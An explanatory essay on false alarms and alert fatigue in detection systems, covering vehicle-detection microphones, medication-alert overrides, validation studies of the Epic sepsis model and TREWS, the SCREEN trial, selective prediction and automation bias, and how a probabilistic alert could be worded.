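In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) tested a system that uses microphones on a car to detect vehicles hidden behind a corner. They set a limit on the share of hazard-free moments in which the system could sound an alarm, then counted the alarms.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
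|---|---|
| 1% | 58 |
| 2% | 107 |
| 5% | 262 |

Even the strictest setting gives about one false alarm a minute. The system processes sound in steps of a tenth of a second. If it makes a decision at each step, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and 1% of those is 360. The actual count is lower, about 60 an hour, because an alarm that continues for several steps counts once.

At the 2% setting, the system detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. A driver could use that warning, but the system also gave a false one every 34 seconds, which would probably make it impractical.

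The rate of 107 false alarms per hour is a rough estimate, because Xu and Sankar counted 11 alarms in 0.103 hours (about six minutes) of hazard-free sound. Their 95% interval runs from 19 to 214 per hour. The recordings come from a parked car at blind junctions, so they don't show how many alarms a driver would hear on an ordinary trip. An earlier decision rule that caught 97% of the vehicles gave about 1,660 false alarms per hour on a moving car.

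### What each false alarm does to the next

Each false alarm gives people a reason to ignore the next alert. The threshold formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that people respond to every alert.

How often doctors respond to alerts can reverse the choice between the two rules for lung cancer, even for someone who cares only about catching cases. Suppose doctors act on 40% of alerts from the X-ray rule, where 1 in 20 is true, and 70% of alerts from the stricter rule, where 1 in 10 is true (both response rates are invented). The X-ray rule then catches 0.90 × 0.40 = 36% of cancers, and the stricter rule catches 0.585 × 0.70 = 41%. The stricter rule catches more whenever doctors are at least 1.54 times as likely to act on its alerts.

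Experiments suggest that people respond to alarms more often when more of the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people's work on another task with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Most of the others responded to all or none. If doctors matched their response rate in the same way, they would act on about 5% of the X-ray alerts, although they ought to act on all of them if missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. They would then catch 4.5% of cancers with the X-ray rule and 6.0% with the stricter rule.

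A system that often misses problems causes a different difficulty. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) describes an experiment in which people did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a second system. When the alarm missed faults, people stopped trusting its silence and checked the system more themselves. When it gave false alarms, they responded less to its alarms and also trusted its silence less. False alarms therefore did more damage overall, although this was a laboratory task in which a missed fault harmed nobody.

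A very reliable alarm may lead people to stop looking for problems themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert. It cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this general kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The absence of an alert is also less reassuring under a stricter rule. Among patients who trigger no alert, about 0.15% have cancer under the X-ray rule and 0.5% under the rule that also requires breathlessness.

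A designer can avoid some of these problems by giving alarms more than one level. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), with alarms that used colours or synthetic speech to show how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained the signal. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the tasks, and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. For lung cancer, a positive X-ray alone (5.0%) might lead to a note in the file, while a positive X-ray in a breathless smoker (24.4%) might justify a phone call. The grades are useful only if the probabilities are calibrated and people don't come to ignore the lowest grade.

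### Overridden medication alerts

Many hospitals' prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of them.

A clinician may be right to override an alert. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers then judged a sample of the overrides.

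| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates might switch off both types, or neither. The allergy alerts need a higher threshold or better data, while the kidney alerts need to be redesigned so that more clinicians act on them.

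### How accurate sepsis alerts are

Hospitals have the most experience with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis seems well suited to automatic alerts because early antibiotics can save a patient's life and the first signs are easy to overlook on a busy ward. An accurate model may still be useless if nobody responds to its alerts, and a prompt response may not help the patient, so studies need to measure the model's accuracy, how staff respond, and whether patients do better.

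The most widely studied sepsis model comes from Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use. It updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Two papers from 2026 tested the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) used data from four US health systems, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) used data from three hospitals in the Boston area. The table includes the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

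| | Michigan, version 1 | Four systems, version 2 | Boston area, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 | 227,091 | 31,951 |
| AUC, counted by stay | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 62% |
| False alarms per true one, counted by stay | 7 | 3–7 | 6 |
| False alarms per true one, counted by score | – | 20–34 | 24 |

The second version is better at ranking patients, but it still raises many false alarms. The last two rows differ because a count by stay treats a patient who triggers 30 alerts as one alarm. A nurse's experience is closer to the count by score. In the four systems, about 5% of the scores for patients who weren't about to develop sepsis were above the threshold. On a ward with 30 patients, the model calculates 2,880 scores a day, so a 5% rate would produce about 144 false alerts a day, or six an hour, if nothing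 suppressed the repeats.

Tuttle and colleagues explain that counting by stay also makes the model look more accurate. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, which was usually short. When they judged each score by what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Wong and colleagues found a smaller fall, to between 0.75 and 0.85, using a 12-hour window. Unlike Tuttle and colleagues, they had tuned the model to each hospital.

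Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend muting them for eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Many patients who eventually develop sepsis trigger a false alarm first, and the mute then hides the true one. A belief network could instead send an alert only when a new observation raises the probability of sepsis. Each alert would then give the doctor new information, such as a new fever, rather than repeat an alert based on the same observations.

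The threshold doesn't transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues needed a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before then, and the study excluded them. Catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of all cases.

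### Alerts about what the doctor already knows

A correct alert can still be useless if it comes after the doctor has recognised the problem. In the Michigan study, the first version of the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of those 843 hadn't received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, or about 38 for each patient whose treatment an alert might have speeded up.

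One reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order repeats the doctor's opinion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

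The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who says Epic's own, better results relied on a different definition of when sepsis begins and weren't wrong. Epic used billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. The definition matters because a later starting time gives the model more information and makes its alerts look earlier.

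The second version has less of this problem. Wong and colleagues also tested it using only scores from before a clinician's first relevant order, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

### Whether clinicians respond

Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with much more involvement from nurses and doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts for 469,419 patient encounters, about one for every 15. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within an hour for 53%. They confirmed sepsis in 38%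 of the alerts they evaluated. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

At clinicians' request, TREWS waits for a sign of organ failure before alerting anyone. This is the same trade-off as waiting for breathlessness in the lung-cancer network. The wait probably helps explain the high response rate, but it can't be the only reason, since the two systems also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. The 38% also reflects clinicians' opinions, which the alert may have influenced.

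*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an early version of the method raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. The team set its next model to alert at a probability of 5% to avoid alert fatigue. That model caught 76% of cases, slightly below the target of 80%.

Hospitals can also require staff to respond to alerts. In a large trial in Saudi Arabia, the software required both the nurse and the doctor to acknowledge each alert, and each did so for a little over 70% of the patients who triggered one. But staff can acknowledge an alert with a click and not act on it. Within 12 hours of an alert, only 14% of these patients had a blood test for lactate, which helps show how severe sepsis is, compared with 10% on wards where the alerts were hidden.

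### Whether patients do better

That trial, SCREEN, provides the best evidence on whether sepsis alerts save lives. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a simple rule instead of a learned model. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The researchers first hid the alerts on all the wards, then made them visible on a few more wards at a time, in random order.

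Of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 patients on the other wards. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% interval: 7% to 23%).

Cifu (2025), in *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, objects that the benefit appears only after the adjustment. The adjustment was necessary because wards moved from hidden to visible alerts as the COVID-19 pandemic developed. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises the trial, reports a COVID-19 diagnosis at admission for 11.8% of patients with alerts and 5.2% of those without, so the two groups' raw death rates aren't comparable. But if the adjustment overcorrected for the pandemic, it could have made the alerts look beneficial when they weren't. The raw death rate was slightly higher with alerts, so Cifu is wrong to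 calculate from the raw figures that alerts saved one life per 1,000 patients.

Alerts may have caused harm too. Patients on wards with alerts had 30% higher odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment. They were less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure. The infections affected only 0.6% of patients with alerts and 0.5% of the others, but a count of interruptions would miss this kind of harm from false alarms.

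Other evidence weakly suggests a benefit. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) studied 718,000 patients in the English health service. Deaths fell after hospitals introduced sepsis screening, but they were already falling. After adjustment for that trend, the fall was significant in two of the three hospital groups that had introduced screening. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies of learned models measured any effect on care. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with alerts, compared with about 60% without.

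*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS with lower mortality and calls the study behind this a trial, but it was a cohort study. Patients in it did better if a clinician had confirmed their alert within three hours. Clinicians may confirm obvious cases sooner, or respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients might do better anyway. Researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were, but not for everything that makes a clinician quick to respond.

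### Staying silent when unsure

A system can also give less wrong advice by withholding its least reliable predictions, which researchers call *selective prediction*. Simulations usually assume that when the AI withholds a prediction, people decide as they would without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians.

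Each clinician treated nine patients who had trouble breathing, all based on real cases. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each has its own treatment. Clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was unreliable.

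| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Withholding them was better than showing them, because it led to about as many missed treatments and fewer unneeded ones. But it was worse than having no AI, at least for these conditions. Missing a treatment can be the more serious error here, because delayed antibiotics can kill a patient with pneumonia.

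Clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a "no", or also focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. All of them had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction could mean either answer, so a one-time explanation wasn't enough. Those who had used such tools before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than without AI, while the others missed them 13 points more often. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

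The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which favored selective prediction. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase in misses.

If a belief network can't use an X-ray because the image is blurred, it can still give a probability based on the other evidence instead of showing nothing. For a smoker, it could show "X-ray unreadable; 3.2% without it". This makes it clear to the doctor that the question is still open, which the message "the model defers to you" apparently didn't.

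### What an alert should carry

An alert should let its reader decide within seconds whether it deserves more time. For a breathless patient with a positive X-ray whose smoking history nobody has recorded, it could read:

> **The patient has a 10% chance of having lung cancer** (alerts start at 4.8%). The new finding today is that the patient is breathless. Dr Lee wrote "X-ray positive" in a report of 3 March. The record doesn't show whether the patient smokes. If they do, the chance is 24%. If they don't, it is 2.8%, and you can dismiss this alert. About 9 in 10 alerts like this are false.

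The second line explains why the alert came now. The third quotes the report instead of only linking to it, because most people in the chatbot experiment never clicked a link. A doctor who knows that the report belongs to another patient can dismiss the alert at once. The fourth line gives the question that would settle whether the alert is still warranted. The network can find this question by trying each missing observation and checking whether any answer would lower the probability below the threshold.

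The last line is the most debatable. It prevents readers from taking the alert as a diagnosis, but people who respond to an alarm only as often as it is right might ignore nine alerts out of ten because of it. Adding a line such as "a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm" might prevent that, but it would make the alert longer.

The evidence for this design is indirect. Sorkin and colleagues' graded alarms support stating a probability, and the response to TREWS suggests that clinicians will evaluate alerts that come with a quick way to record a judgement. But TREWS and the Epic model differ in too many ways to show which part of an alert matters, and SCREEN compared visible alerts with hidden ones, so it didn't test wording. A hospital could test whether showing the evidence helps by keeping the model and threshold the same and randomly assigning wards to a short alert or one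 with the evidence. It should then compare how often clinicians act on true and on false alerts, and how long each decision takes. If the evidence only makes clinicians act more often on both, it has made them more compliant without helping them tell true alerts from false ones.
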